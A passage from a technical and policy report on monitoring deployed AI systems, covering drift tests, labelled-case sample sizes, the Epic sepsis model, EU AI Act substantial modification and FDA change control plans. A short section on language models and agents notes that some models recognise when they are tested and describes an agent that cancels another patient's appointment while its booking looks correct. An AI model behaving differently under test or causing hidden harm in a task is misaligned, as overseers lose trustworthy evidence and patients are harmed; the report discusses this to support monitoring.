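By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The index is therefore too low to trigger an alert, although the share of patients over 80 has doubled. These thresholds are conventions with no special meaning for emergency triage.

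A two-sample test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the difference between two sets of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Here, 50% of the test patients and 40% of this month's patients are under 50, so the gap is at least 10 percentage points. With 4,000 patients in the test set and 3,000 this month, chance alone would produce a gap above 3.3 points only about one time in 20. The test therefore clearly detects a difference, even though the PSI for the same data stayed below its limit.

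Both methods depend heavily on the number of patients. With a year's data, a gap of only 2.3 points triggers an alarm on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even if the gap has no practical importance. The PSI has a problem with small samples instead. When a single day's 100 patients are divided into ten groups, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.09, so a daily chart would often cross 0.1 when nothing had changed.

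Testing each input separately creates two more problems. If the hospital tests each of the triage model's seven inputs every month at the 5% level, it has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in any month, assuming the inputs are independent. Separate tests can also miss a change in how inputs combine. Low blood pressure and a fast pulse might each be as common as before but occur together more often. To detect this, an analyst can train a second model to tell baseline patients from current ones. If it does better than chance on patients it has not seen, the two groups differ.

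Even a correct alarm does not show that performance fell. If the model still flags 85% of urgent patients over 80 and 91% of younger ones, the change in patients' ages lowers its overall sensitivity only from 90% to 89%. Conversely, if a new infection needs rapid treatment but leaves patients' vital signs nearly normal on arrival, the model may miss more urgent patients even though its inputs look the same as before. Tests on inputs cannot detect this kind of drift, because the change is in the relation between the inputs and the correct result.

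Drift tests are most useful for finding sudden technical faults. If an update causes the records software to send temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, a test on that input will detect the change the same day, long before doctors have reviewed enough charts to notice the error. For slower changes, an alarm is a good reason to review more charts, particularly from the group that has grown.

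### Figures that change for the wrong reason

Hospitals can also track simple summaries of the model's results, but some of these depend on how many patients are urgent. Precision, which the fairness comparison called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are truly urgent. If *p* is the share of all patients who are urgent,

precision = *p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

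The table shows what happens among 100 patients if an outbreak doubles the number of urgent cases. Specificity is 0.90 throughout.

| | 10 urgent, sensitivity 0.90 | 20 urgent, sensitivity 0.90 | 20 urgent, sensitivity 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients flagged | 9 | 18 | 16 |
| False alarms | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Precision rises from 0.50 to 0.69 although the model is unchanged. If the model also gets worse and misses one urgent patient in five, precision still rises to 0.67. A hospital that tracked only precision, perhaps because flagged patients are the easiest to follow up, would report an improvement in both cases.

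The number of flags is just as ambiguous. In the second column, the model flags 26 patients instead of 18. It would also flag 26 if there were still 10 urgent patients but false alarms had risen from nine to 17. An outbreak requires more doctors, but if false alarms have risen, the model needs correcting.

Accuracy can stay the same while the errors become more dangerous. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent, the approved model flags 90 of the urgent patients and leaves 810 of the 900 other patients unflagged, so its accuracy is 0.90. If it later flags 80 of the urgent patients and leaves 820 of the others unflagged, its accuracy is still 0.90, but it misses 20 urgent patients instead of 10. Its sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, while its specificity has risen from 0.90 to 0.911.

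Sensitivity and specificity are better suited to long-term comparison, because sensitivity is calculated only from urgent patients and specificity only from non-urgent ones. Both can still change with the mix of patients within those groups, as they did when patients became older, so the hospital should also calculate them by age.

### How many labelled cases a decline takes to show

Sensitivity requires labelled urgent cases, and these accumulate slowly. To find out how many the hospital needs, it first chooses the decline it wants to detect, from *p*₀ to *p*₁. It also chooses how often it will accept a false alarm and how likely it wants to be to notice a real decline. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detection (the test's power), the number of labelled urgent cases is about

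*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, the two terms in the numerator are 0.588 and 0.300. Dividing their sum by 0.05 and squaring the result gives about 315 cases.

The hospital sees 10 urgent patients a day. If doctors review a random fifth of all charts, or 20 a day, they will find about two urgent patients among them. Collecting 315 urgent cases then takes 158 days. During that time the weaker model misses about 79 more urgent patients than the approved version would have, and the hospital still has a one-in-five chance of not noticing the decline.

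The wait is far longer for patients over 80. Detecting a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 takes about 430 urgent cases. This age group makes up 15% of urgent patients, so the same random review finds 0.3 of these cases a day, and the hospital needs nearly four years to collect enough. By then, the provider will probably have replaced the model several times.

These calculations treat 0.90 and 0.85 as exact, but both are estimates from the original test. If the hospital allows for the uncertainty in the 0.90, which came from 400 urgent patients, it needs well over 1,000 new cases to establish a fall of 0.05. A small test before release therefore makes later monitoring harder, and the hospital cannot fully compensate for that, however carefully it works.

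Better sampling can save much of the time. Only about 7.5 of the hospital's patients each day are over 80, so doctors who review 20 charts a day could cover all of them and still review about 12.5 charts from younger patients.

| Review plan | Urgent patients over 80 found per day | Time to reach 430 |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all patients | 0.3 | 3.9 years |
| Every patient over 80 | 1.5 | 9.4 months |
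| Every patient over 80 in four similar hospitals | 6 | 2.4 months |

Because the second plan reviews fewer younger patients, it takes about six months instead of five to detect the overall fall from 0.90 to 0.85. The hospital must also weight the two age groups by their true shares when it calculates overall sensitivity. Without weights, the extra older patients would lower the calculated figure to about 0.88 even if sensitivity were still 0.90. Pooling results from four hospitals needs similar care, because the average can hide a decline at one of them.

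To measure overall sensitivity, the hospital can use the model's scores to choose which charts to review. Only one of the 82 patients the model leaves unflagged each day is urgent, so a random sample would contain mostly patients with minor problems such as sprained ankles and sore throats. Suppose four out of five missed patients are among the 20 unflagged patients with the highest scores. Doctors could then review 10 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. With the right weights, this would cut the wait from just over five months to about three and a half, for the same number of charts. Doctors would still need to review some patients with low scores, because the model could unexpectedly give a very low score to someone who is very ill.

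Testing only for a decline also reduces the number of cases needed from 315 to about 250. Testing more often does not help by itself, because if the hospital runs an ordinary 5% test on each month's new cases, an unchanged model has about a 46% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. Cumulative sum charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, add up small deviations over time, and the hospital can set the alarm limit so that false alarms remain rare.

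### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company, sells the records software that many US hospitals use. The software included a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is one of the best-known examples of a hospital model that did worse in use than its documentation suggested. In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

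Epic's documentation listed an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged patients in 18% of hospital stays but caught only a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

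Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore combines differences in patients, settings and definitions, and these numbers alone do not show how much the model's performance had fallen. Still, the results gave hospitals good reason to distrust the documented figures until they had tested the model on their own patients.

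The Michigan researchers could examine so many stays because they identified sepsis automatically, by applying fixed criteria to the diagnoses, test results and treatments in the records. This costs much less than paying doctors to read charts. The method works less well for properties such as triage urgency, which records seldom contain in a usable form.

The pandemic then showed how quickly the conditions of use can change. In another 2021 study, Wong and colleagues compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases at each of 24 US hospitals. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals could not tell from the count alone whether the model was finding more very ill patients or confusing COVID-19 with sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its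 alerts off in April 2020.

Epic revised the model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before use, according to the health news outlet STAT. Local training can improve performance, but it also gives each hospital its own version, which needs its own baseline. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan found that the original model did much worse when they counted only predictions made before staff started treating the patient. Earlier good results had partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A monitoring plan for such a model therefore has to specify when a prediction must be made to count, as well as how the disease is defined.

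### What practitioners find hard

Many organisations that monitor AI seem to face similar problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three online workshops in April and May 2025 to collect them. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants. (These add up to 216, although Rao and colleagues also give a total of over 250.) The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The table gives examples of these categories for the triage model.

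| Category | Example for the triage model | Some of the problems listed |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Sensitivity among the hospital's patients | Setting baselines and thresholds, finding reliable labels, detecting drift |
| Operations | Whether vital signs arrive in time | Logs scattered across systems, hidden labour costs |
| Human factors | Whether nurses notice errors | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
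| Security | Whether someone can manipulate a score | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Whether the hospital keeps to the intended purpose | Complex and changing rules, little tracking of breaches of terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether waiting times change across a region | No agreed measures of benefit, harms that no single incident report captures |

Other problems affect every category. Practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, and organisations shared little information about incidents. Several practitioners also complained about the cost and the shortage of qualified staff. One participant said people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results. Ignoring it is a serious weakness when a hospital labels only about 60 urgent patients a month. If a model's true sensitivity stayed at 0.90, monthly measurements between 0.82 and 0.98 would be normal.

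Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, but the counts measure what people chose to discuss, not how often a problem occurs. The workshops attracted people who already cared about monitoring, and the report focuses on generative AI. The report does not test the methods it discusses, so it is mainly useful for showing which questions practitioners consider unsettled.

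Some measures can carry over from testing to use. For the triage model, sensitivity can carry over if doctors apply the original definition of "urgent". The simulation with nurses can also carry over. Precision can carry over only if the hospital also reports how many of its patients were urgent.

### From a binding template to guidance

The EU originally planned to answer part of this question by law. Article 72(3) of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a post-market monitoring plan. The earlier text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding measure, called an implementing act, by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of the elements it had to include.

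On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to remove this requirement. The European Parliament and Council agreed but obliged the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The template is voluntary, according to the preamble. Providers still need a plan, but they no longer have to use a common format.

The new date also leaves providers of Annex III systems less time to prepare. On the current dates, they will have the template three months before the high-risk rules apply, instead of six months under the old timetable.

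DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, had asked for the change in its position paper *Digital simplification package* (2025). It argued that a uniform template would stop providers from adapting their plans to the system and its risks, and complained that companies have little chance to contribute when the Commission drafts an implementing act. The preamble to the final law likewise refers to flexibility for providers to suit the plan to their organisation.

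There is a good technical case for this view. A monthly sensitivity figure is somewhat useful in a hospital with 300 urgent patients a month, but meaningless for a model that looks for a disease with two cases a month. A binding template in early 2026 would also have come before the European standard on accuracy, so the Commission might have required measures that the standard later contradicted. Experts in the NIST workshops described monitoring as specific to each use.

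EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with groups such as Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, criticised the whole amending law for relying more on future guidance and weakening accountability. That criticism also applies to the template, because a provider can ignore voluntary guidance without breaking the law, and an authority that receives 50 plans in different formats will find it hard to see what each one leaves out.

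The need for flexibility is a strong reason not to impose uniform metrics, but a weak reason not to require every provider to report the same items. A binding template could have let each provider choose its own metric and still required it to state the definition, the threshold, the sampling method and the number of cases. The triage provider could have filled in such a form as easily as the maker of a CV-sorting tool. The Commission can still put these items in its guidance, and notified bodies could ask for them, but a provider that relies on internal control may have nobody requiring it to state them.

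*Proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from CPME, the committee that represents Europe's national medical associations, urged lawmakers to keep the AI Act's safeguards for medical devices, including continuous monitoring of algorithms. The final law kept medical devices under the Act's main rules. But it also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law protects people equally well, so that particular AI Act requirements need not apply in full. The Commission cannot limit Article 72 in this way, but it may limit Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements against which providers monitor their systems.

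### Language models and agents

People keep finding new uses for a general chat assistant, unlike a triage model, which does one job. New uses can change the assistant's average performance even if nobody changes the assistant. Suppose a hospital approves one for writing discharge letters and answering questions about medicines. In the test, four out of five requests were for letters. 95% of the letters and 70% of the answers were acceptable, so 90% of all responses were acceptable. A year later, half the requests are for letters and half are questions about medicines. The assistant does each task as well as before, but only 82.5% of its responses are now acceptable.

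The hospital therefore has to monitor what people use the assistant for, as well as how well it performs. It can sort a sample of requests by task and report results for each task separately. Requests that fit no approved task deserve extra attention, because the first assessment contains no figures for them. However, as Rao and colleagues note, logs do not reliably show what a user intended, and analyzing conversations in detail can invade privacy. Some staff also use AI services through personal accounts, which the hospital cannot see.

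The assistant may also change, since vendors often update their models. To detect this, the hospital can run the same few hundred test requests every week and compare the results. An unexpected change would suggest that the vendor had altered something, even if it had not announced an update. These fixed tests do not cover new kinds of request, so the hospital still needs a sample from actual use.

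Paying people to judge free text is expensive, so many organisations use another language model instead. An imperfect judge can make a decline look smaller than it is. Suppose it approves 95% of the good answers but also half of the bad ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are good, it approves 860. If only 700 are good, it approves 815. The true share of good answers has fallen by 10 percentage points, but the reported share has fallen by only 4.5. The hospital can correct for this if people regularly check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including the answers it approved.

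Some models can recognise that they are being tested, which weakens any inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use.

When a hospital uses an agent, it also has to be able to find out what the agent did. An agent that arranges follow-up appointments might read a patient's record, search a calendar, send a message and update a booking system. Each program keeps its own log, and the final booking may look correct even if the agent cancelled another patient's appointment to make room. To find such an error, the hospital needs a shared identifier that links all the steps of a task across the logs. It also needs to record the versions of the model, the instructions and the tools. Reviewing complete tasks takes much more work than checking final results, so the hospital might review every task in which the agent cancelled or deleted something, and a random sample of the rest.

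## Deciding when a system must be assessed again

Monitoring will sooner or later show a change, such as the release of version 1.1 of the triage model or a fall in sensitivity among the hospital's patients. Someone then has to decide whether the first assessment is still valid. Requiring a new assessment for every small update would give providers a reason to stop improving their products, but if updates never required one, the certificate would eventually describe a model no longer in use.

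### The legal test, question by question

The AI Act's test is the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23). It covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use, and it comes down to three questions:

1. Has the system changed?
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
3. Does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed? Either is enough.

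If the system has changed in a way the provider did not foresee, and the answer to the third question is yes, the system needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), as the European Commission reproduces it, this holds even if the current deployer keeps using the system and nobody sells it again.

On the first question, Schnurr proposes that official guidance list changes at four layers: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. For the triage model, these could be retraining, a new source of vital signs, a looser filter for implausible temperatures, and a decision to send flags to a receptionist instead of a triage nurse. The last change leaves the software untouched but removes the human oversight that the provider tested.

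It can also be unclear when a change has taken place. Software companies often test a new version on a random share of users before releasing it. If the triage provider sent one patient in ten to version 1.1, this could count as research on a future version or as use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such trials of high-risk systems under conditions that include a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of participants.

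The third question is the hardest, because "affect" has no agreed threshold. An update that raises sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.92 changes how well the system meets the accuracy requirement, but the system still meets it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page suggests a low threshold, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. But Article 3(23) requires that the change actually affect compliance, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

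The EU's general product rules point to a higher threshold. Recital 128 refers to the established meaning of substantial modification in those rules, which the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide explains. As Schnurr summarises it, a modification is substantial if the first risk assessment did not cover it, or if it brings a new danger or worsens a known one, and the product then needs additional safeguards. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. On this reading, the improvement to 0.92 would not need a new assessment unless it created a risk elsewhere, for example by raising many more false alarms.

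When a new assessment is necessary, the Blue Guide does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. If the triage provider redesigned only the screen, it would have to repeat the simulation with nurses but could keep the sensitivity results from the 4,000 patients.

The European Commission must still issue more detailed guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. The Commission planned to publish them during 2026, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December. In the meantime, providers can look at guidance on similar rules. Schnurr points to a flowchart with examples for medical device software, and to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act,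 the EU's security law for digital products. The draft's criteria include whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible or a known risk more likely.

### Changes the provider determined in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical file. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 43, but when the European Commission explained its proposal, it described changes only to the procedure for products that other EU laws also cover, not to this exception.

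In Recital 128, "continue to learn" means that a system automatically adapts how it carries out its functions. The provider retrains the triage model and then releases a new version, so on a strict reading the exception does not cover it. But the second question of the general test already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the assessment, so this matters less than it seems.

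Neither rule specifies how precisely the provider must describe a planned change. A description such as "we will improve the model regularly" would cover almost any change and set no limits on the provider. The exception refers to changes in performance as well as in the system, which suggests that the description should include limits on performance. Schnurr likewise argues that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The triage provider could declare up to four retrainings a year on the same seven inputs and require each new version to meet every floor on the metric sheet. Adding blood test results as an eighth input would then fall outside the plan.

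### A recruitment system and four variants

Schnurr tests the definition on a hypothetical retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor assessed the system only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined profile of skills. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used for training or validation, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos.

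This is probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. The system's purpose has changed from one use listed in Annex III to another, and the new data and the video feature may both change its performance and risks. Schnurr then considers variants of the case in which only one thing changes. He leaves them largely open, so the last two columns of the table show how the three questions apply to them.

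| Variant | What stays the same | Likely answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its job openings | Software and data | Unclear | Whether a wider purpose within one listed use counts as a different purpose |
| HR retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications | Kind of data, purpose | Probably not substantial if planned | Whether the vendor set limits on shifts between demographic groups |
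| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Code and training data | Depends on the settings | Whether the vendor assessed the settings that HR chose |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly | Purpose | Probably substantial unless planned | Whether the first assessment covered such a replacement |

The first variant is the hardest. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another can be presumed substantial, but he finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use. Screening accountants and screening shop assistants are both recruitment, but the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level retail jobs, so there is no evidence that it ranks accountants well. The better view is that the purpose has changed, though a vendor could object that its stated purpose has not changed and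 that the retailer is ignoring the instructions.

In the third variant, HR changed the weights through an interface that the vendor supplied. The vendor therefore expected customers to adjust the weights, but it may not have tested every combination. If HR gave much more weight to uninterrupted employment, for example, the system might rank parents lower than it did in the vendor's tests.

The fourth variant hardly fits the exception for systems that continue to learn, because the vendor replaces a component and the system does not adapt by itself. Separate rules for general-purpose models can also cause confusion. The European Commission treats all versions that one company develops from the same large initial training run as one model, even if it sells them under new names. Another company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's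 generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a modification counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

These rules determine who has duties for the model, but not whether the recruitment system needs a new assessment. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand CVs would use far less than a third of the original computing power, but it could change which candidates reach the shortlist. The vendor therefore has to test the whole recruitment system again even when the model is legally the same.

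The variants also show how much depends on the scope of the first assessment. Schnurr describes this scope as a strategic choice for the provider, because it determines in advance who will bear the burden of later re-assessments. A broad assessment can cover changes that would otherwise require a new one, but only if the provider has evidence for everything it includes. Suppose the triage provider wants to let hospitals choose their own cut-off, and tests four values on the 4,000 patients:

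| Cut-off | Urgent patients flagged | Non-urgent patients left unflagged | Meets both floors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 376 of 400 (0.94) | 2,952 of 3,600 (0.82) | No, too many false alarms |
| 0.25 | 368 of 400 (0.92) | 3,132 of 3,600 (0.87) | Yes |
| 0.30 | 360 of 400 (0.90) | 3,240 of 3,600 (0.90) | Yes |
| 0.35 | 352 of 400 (0.88) | 3,348 of 3,600 (0.93) | No, the interval for sensitivity starts at 0.84 |

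The provider can declare a range from 0.25 to 0.30, and a hospital's move within that range then counts as a planned change. If the provider assessed only 0.30, it would save some work, but a hospital that preferred 0.25 would have to ask for a new version or risk making a substantial modification itself.

### When the world changes and the system does not

All of these cases start with a change to the system or its purpose. But sensitivity can also fall while the provider and the hospital leave everything as it was, for example because a new infection produces symptoms that the model has never seen. A dashboard that tracks only current performance merges the two situations. To separate them, the provider can keep the approved version and run it alongside the current one, version 1.3, on both the original test patients and a recent sample:

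| Version and patients | Sensitivity if the world changed | Sensitivity if the system changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, original test patients | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.3, original test patients | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 1.0, recent patients | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 1.3, recent patients | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The hospital's dashboard shows only the last row, which is the same in both situations. The comparison works only if the provider has kept version 1.0 working and doctors have labelled the recent patients using the original definition of "urgent". Real results may be less clear, because both causes can operate at once.

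If the world has changed but the system has not, the decline is not a substantial modification. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that the evolution of an AI system has no legal consequences in principle, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it in their risk management. Under Article 20 of the Act, these providers must also immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think that it no longer meets the requirements. A reliable measurement of 0.84 against a declared floor of 0.85 would be such a reason.

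The correction may itself be a modification. In Ferrario's triage case, the outbreak did not modify the system, but the provider's response did. Ferrario concludes that the system remained the same only if the provider had committed to such changes in advance.

A provider therefore has good reason to plan remedies in advance. In the invented example, the hospital could lower the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25 on the day it confirms the decline, because the first assessment covered that setting. This might restore enough sensitivity while the provider prepares a retrained version. Without a planned remedy, a provider would have to either leave a weak model in use or switch it off while waiting for a new assessment.

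### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The US Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance recommends three parts:

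- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It also states whether they will happen automatically, and whether every device will receive the same update.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version against set acceptance criteria and deliver the update to users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

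For the triage model, the description could permit quarterly retraining on the same seven inputs. The protocol could require every version to pass the original floors before release, and the impact assessment could cover whether retraining on data from recent patients might make the model worse for patients over 80.

Two features tie later versions of a device to the one that the FDA approved. First, in the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device after each modification with the device before any modification, and describes the cumulative effect of all of them. The second applies to the most common route to the US market, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the law allows comparison only with the version from before the planned changes. Without this limit, small declines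 in one product could add up and lower the standard for the next. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020. Most AI devices on the US market still have no plan, partly because the FDA cleared many of them before the 2022 law. There is little public evidence on how devices perform after several updates under a plan, so the case for these plans rests mainly on their design.

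The FDA's plan and the AI Act's exception have the same purpose, but an outside authority always reviews the FDA's plan in advance. In the EU, a notified body can examine planned changes when it assesses a medical device. Under internal control, which applies to the recruitment system, the provider alone decides whether its description of future changes is precise enough. A market surveillance authority may disagree later, but by then the provider may have released several updates.

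### Six updates that each pass

Suppose the triage provider's rule is that a new version may lose at most 0.01 of sensitivity compared with the previous one. The provider releases six updates, each slightly worse at finding urgent patients, perhaps because it designed each one to reduce false alarms. It tests them all on the same 400 urgent patients.

| Version | Urgent patients flagged | Sensitivity | Change from previous version | Change from version 1.0 |
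|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 360 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 1.1 | 356 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1.2 | 352 | 0.88 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1.3 | 348 | 0.87 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 1.4 | 344 | 0.86 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| 1.5 | 340 | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 1.6 | 336 | 0.84 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

Every update satisfies the rule, so the provider's software raises no alarm, even though the last version is below the floor of 0.85. A direct comparison with the floor would have stopped version 1.6. The provider's original rule, which version 1.0 had to pass, would have stopped version 1.2, because it requires the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the floor. The interval starts just above 0.855 for version 1.1 and at about 0.845 for version 1.2.

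The law only partly covers this case. Article 3(23) refers to "a change", which encourages providers to judge each update separately. Version 1.6 plainly affects compliance because it falls below the declared level, but this is less clear for versions 1.2 to 1.5. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider adding a periodic check of whether a series of small updates together amounts to a substantial modification. He notes that the benefit has to be weighed against the extra work. The triage provider would have little extra work, because it would only need to add a column to its test report showing the change from version 1.0.

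Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful. If version 1.1 had raised sensitivity to 0.94 and version 1.2 had reduced it to 0.90, a comparison with version 1.0 would show no loss, and the provider would miss the problem with the second update. The provider should make both comparisons and replace the original baseline only after a new assessment.

Testing all versions on the same patients also matters. If the provider drew 400 new urgent patients for each test, chance alone would make about a third of equally good updates appear to lose more than 0.01. A fixed test set avoids this problem, but developers who see the results after every update may gradually adapt the model to those patients. The provider can guard against this by adding a fresh sample each year, labelled using the original definition, and running version 1.0 on it as well.

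### The costs of re-assessing too often or too seldom

Re-assessment takes staff time and money, but the delay may do more harm. Suppose an update raises sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.95 without more false alarms, and a new assessment takes three months. During those months, a hospital with 10 urgent patients a day would miss about 45 more of them than it would with the new version. Frequent re-assessment also occupies notified bodies that could be examining new products. Schnurr warns that a very broad reading of substantial modification could discourage providers and deployers from improving their systems. A provider might also postpone a security fix to combine several changes in one assessment.

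Re-assessing too rarely also harms patients, but the harm is less visible. In every ten days, version 1.1 would miss one more urgent patient than version 1.0, and version 1.6 would miss six more. If the provider released the six updates above three months apart, after 18 months the hospital would have missed about 190 more urgent patients than with the approved model. No single update would have looked dangerous, and the certificate would still show a pass.

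The provider can reduce both problems by separating the test from the full assessment. Doctors have already labelled the 4,000 test patients, so the provider can quickly test every update on them. It can then reserve the full assessment for versions that fall outside the declared plan, for example because they use a new input or serve a wider purpose. A version that falls below a required minimum on the test should not reach the hospital.

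## Recording assessment and monitoring in one form

Two years after release, someone who wants to enforce a minimum has to find it, along with the definition of "urgent", the test patients and the version that passed. In the triage example, these details are spread across a metric sheet, a technical file, a certificate, the hospital's chart reviews and a test report for every update. Several research groups have proposed a single record that the first assessor starts and later assessors continue. Each group builds the record around a definition of the system, a score, an argument or a computer file.

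### What makes it the same system

The proposal that starts from a definition goes back to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank, one by one. Many philosophers concluded that human-made objects have no clear identity over time, but Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas disagreed. In their theory, function+, two objects can be the same even if their materials differ, as long as they share a function, an operating principle and the arrangement of parts that engineers consider normal. An aeroplane and a rocket both fly, but they are not the same because they work on different principles.

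Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adapted this theory to AI. Many different models can do the same job, so AI systems seldom have a normal arrangement of parts, and what counts as working properly depends on the setting. He therefore used trustworthiness to fill the gap. His description of a system has three parts:

- The function is what the system produces and from what, such as "predict X using Y". A provider can state it broadly or narrowly.
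- The trustworthiness profile is the list of commitments, which he calls contracts. Examples are accuracy above 90%, or 99.9% uptime over any 30 days.
- The trustworthiness level, τ(*t*), is a number that summarises how well the system meets its commitments at time *t*.

A system is therefore the same at times *t*₁ and *t*₂ if and only if its function and profile are the same at both times and τ(*t*₁) = τ(*t*₂). Two systems at one time are the same if and only if they match in these three respects, which is the criterion that applied to the airport dispute. In one of Ferrario's examples, two parcel-sorting machines run on different models and cost different amounts to maintain, but they count as identical as long as their levels match, which the managers who pay for them find hard to accept.

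Ferrario requires exactly equal levels because a tolerance would break a basic rule of identity, that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. With a tolerance of 0.01, each of the six triage updates would count as the same as the version before it, but the last would not count as the same as the first, because its level was 0.06 lower.

To keep small fluctuations from ending a system's existence, he lets the level change in steps. In his simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment:

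| Accuracy | Level |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 1 |
| From 0.70 to just under 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Under 0.70 | 0 |

For real systems, Ferrario proposes steps across several measures at once, so that each combination of accuracy and safety, for instance, falls into a high, medium or low region. Regulators would consider re-assessing a system when it crosses from one region to another. He suggests that software could learn the regions from data, but people would first have to make the difficult judgement of which examples are high, medium or low.

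### Testing the criterion on the triage model

Without steps, the criterion treats improvement and decline alike. If the level is the triage model's sensitivity, an update that raises it from 0.90 to 0.92 produces a different system, and so does one that lowers it to 0.88. Few regulators would want a new assessment just because sensitivity rose.

Steps solve this problem, but they make the result depend on where the boundaries fall. The triage model sorted exactly 3,600 of its 4,000 test patients correctly, so its accuracy is 0.90 and its level is 1. One more error would halve the level, and the model would count as a different system. Another 799 errors after that would not change the level again, because accuracy would then be exactly 0.70. The result depends just as much on the choice of commitments. If accuracy were the only commitment, a model that flags nobody would count as the same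 system, because it has the same accuracy.

The criterion also differs from the AI Act when performance falls but the software stays the same. Suppose a new infection lowers the triage model's level to 0.5. For Ferrario, the original system no longer exists. Under the Act, only a change to the system can be a substantial modification, so the provider still has the same certified product and must correct it. The Act's view is more practical here, because closing the file on version 1.0 would separate the finding that performance fell from the baseline needed to interpret it.

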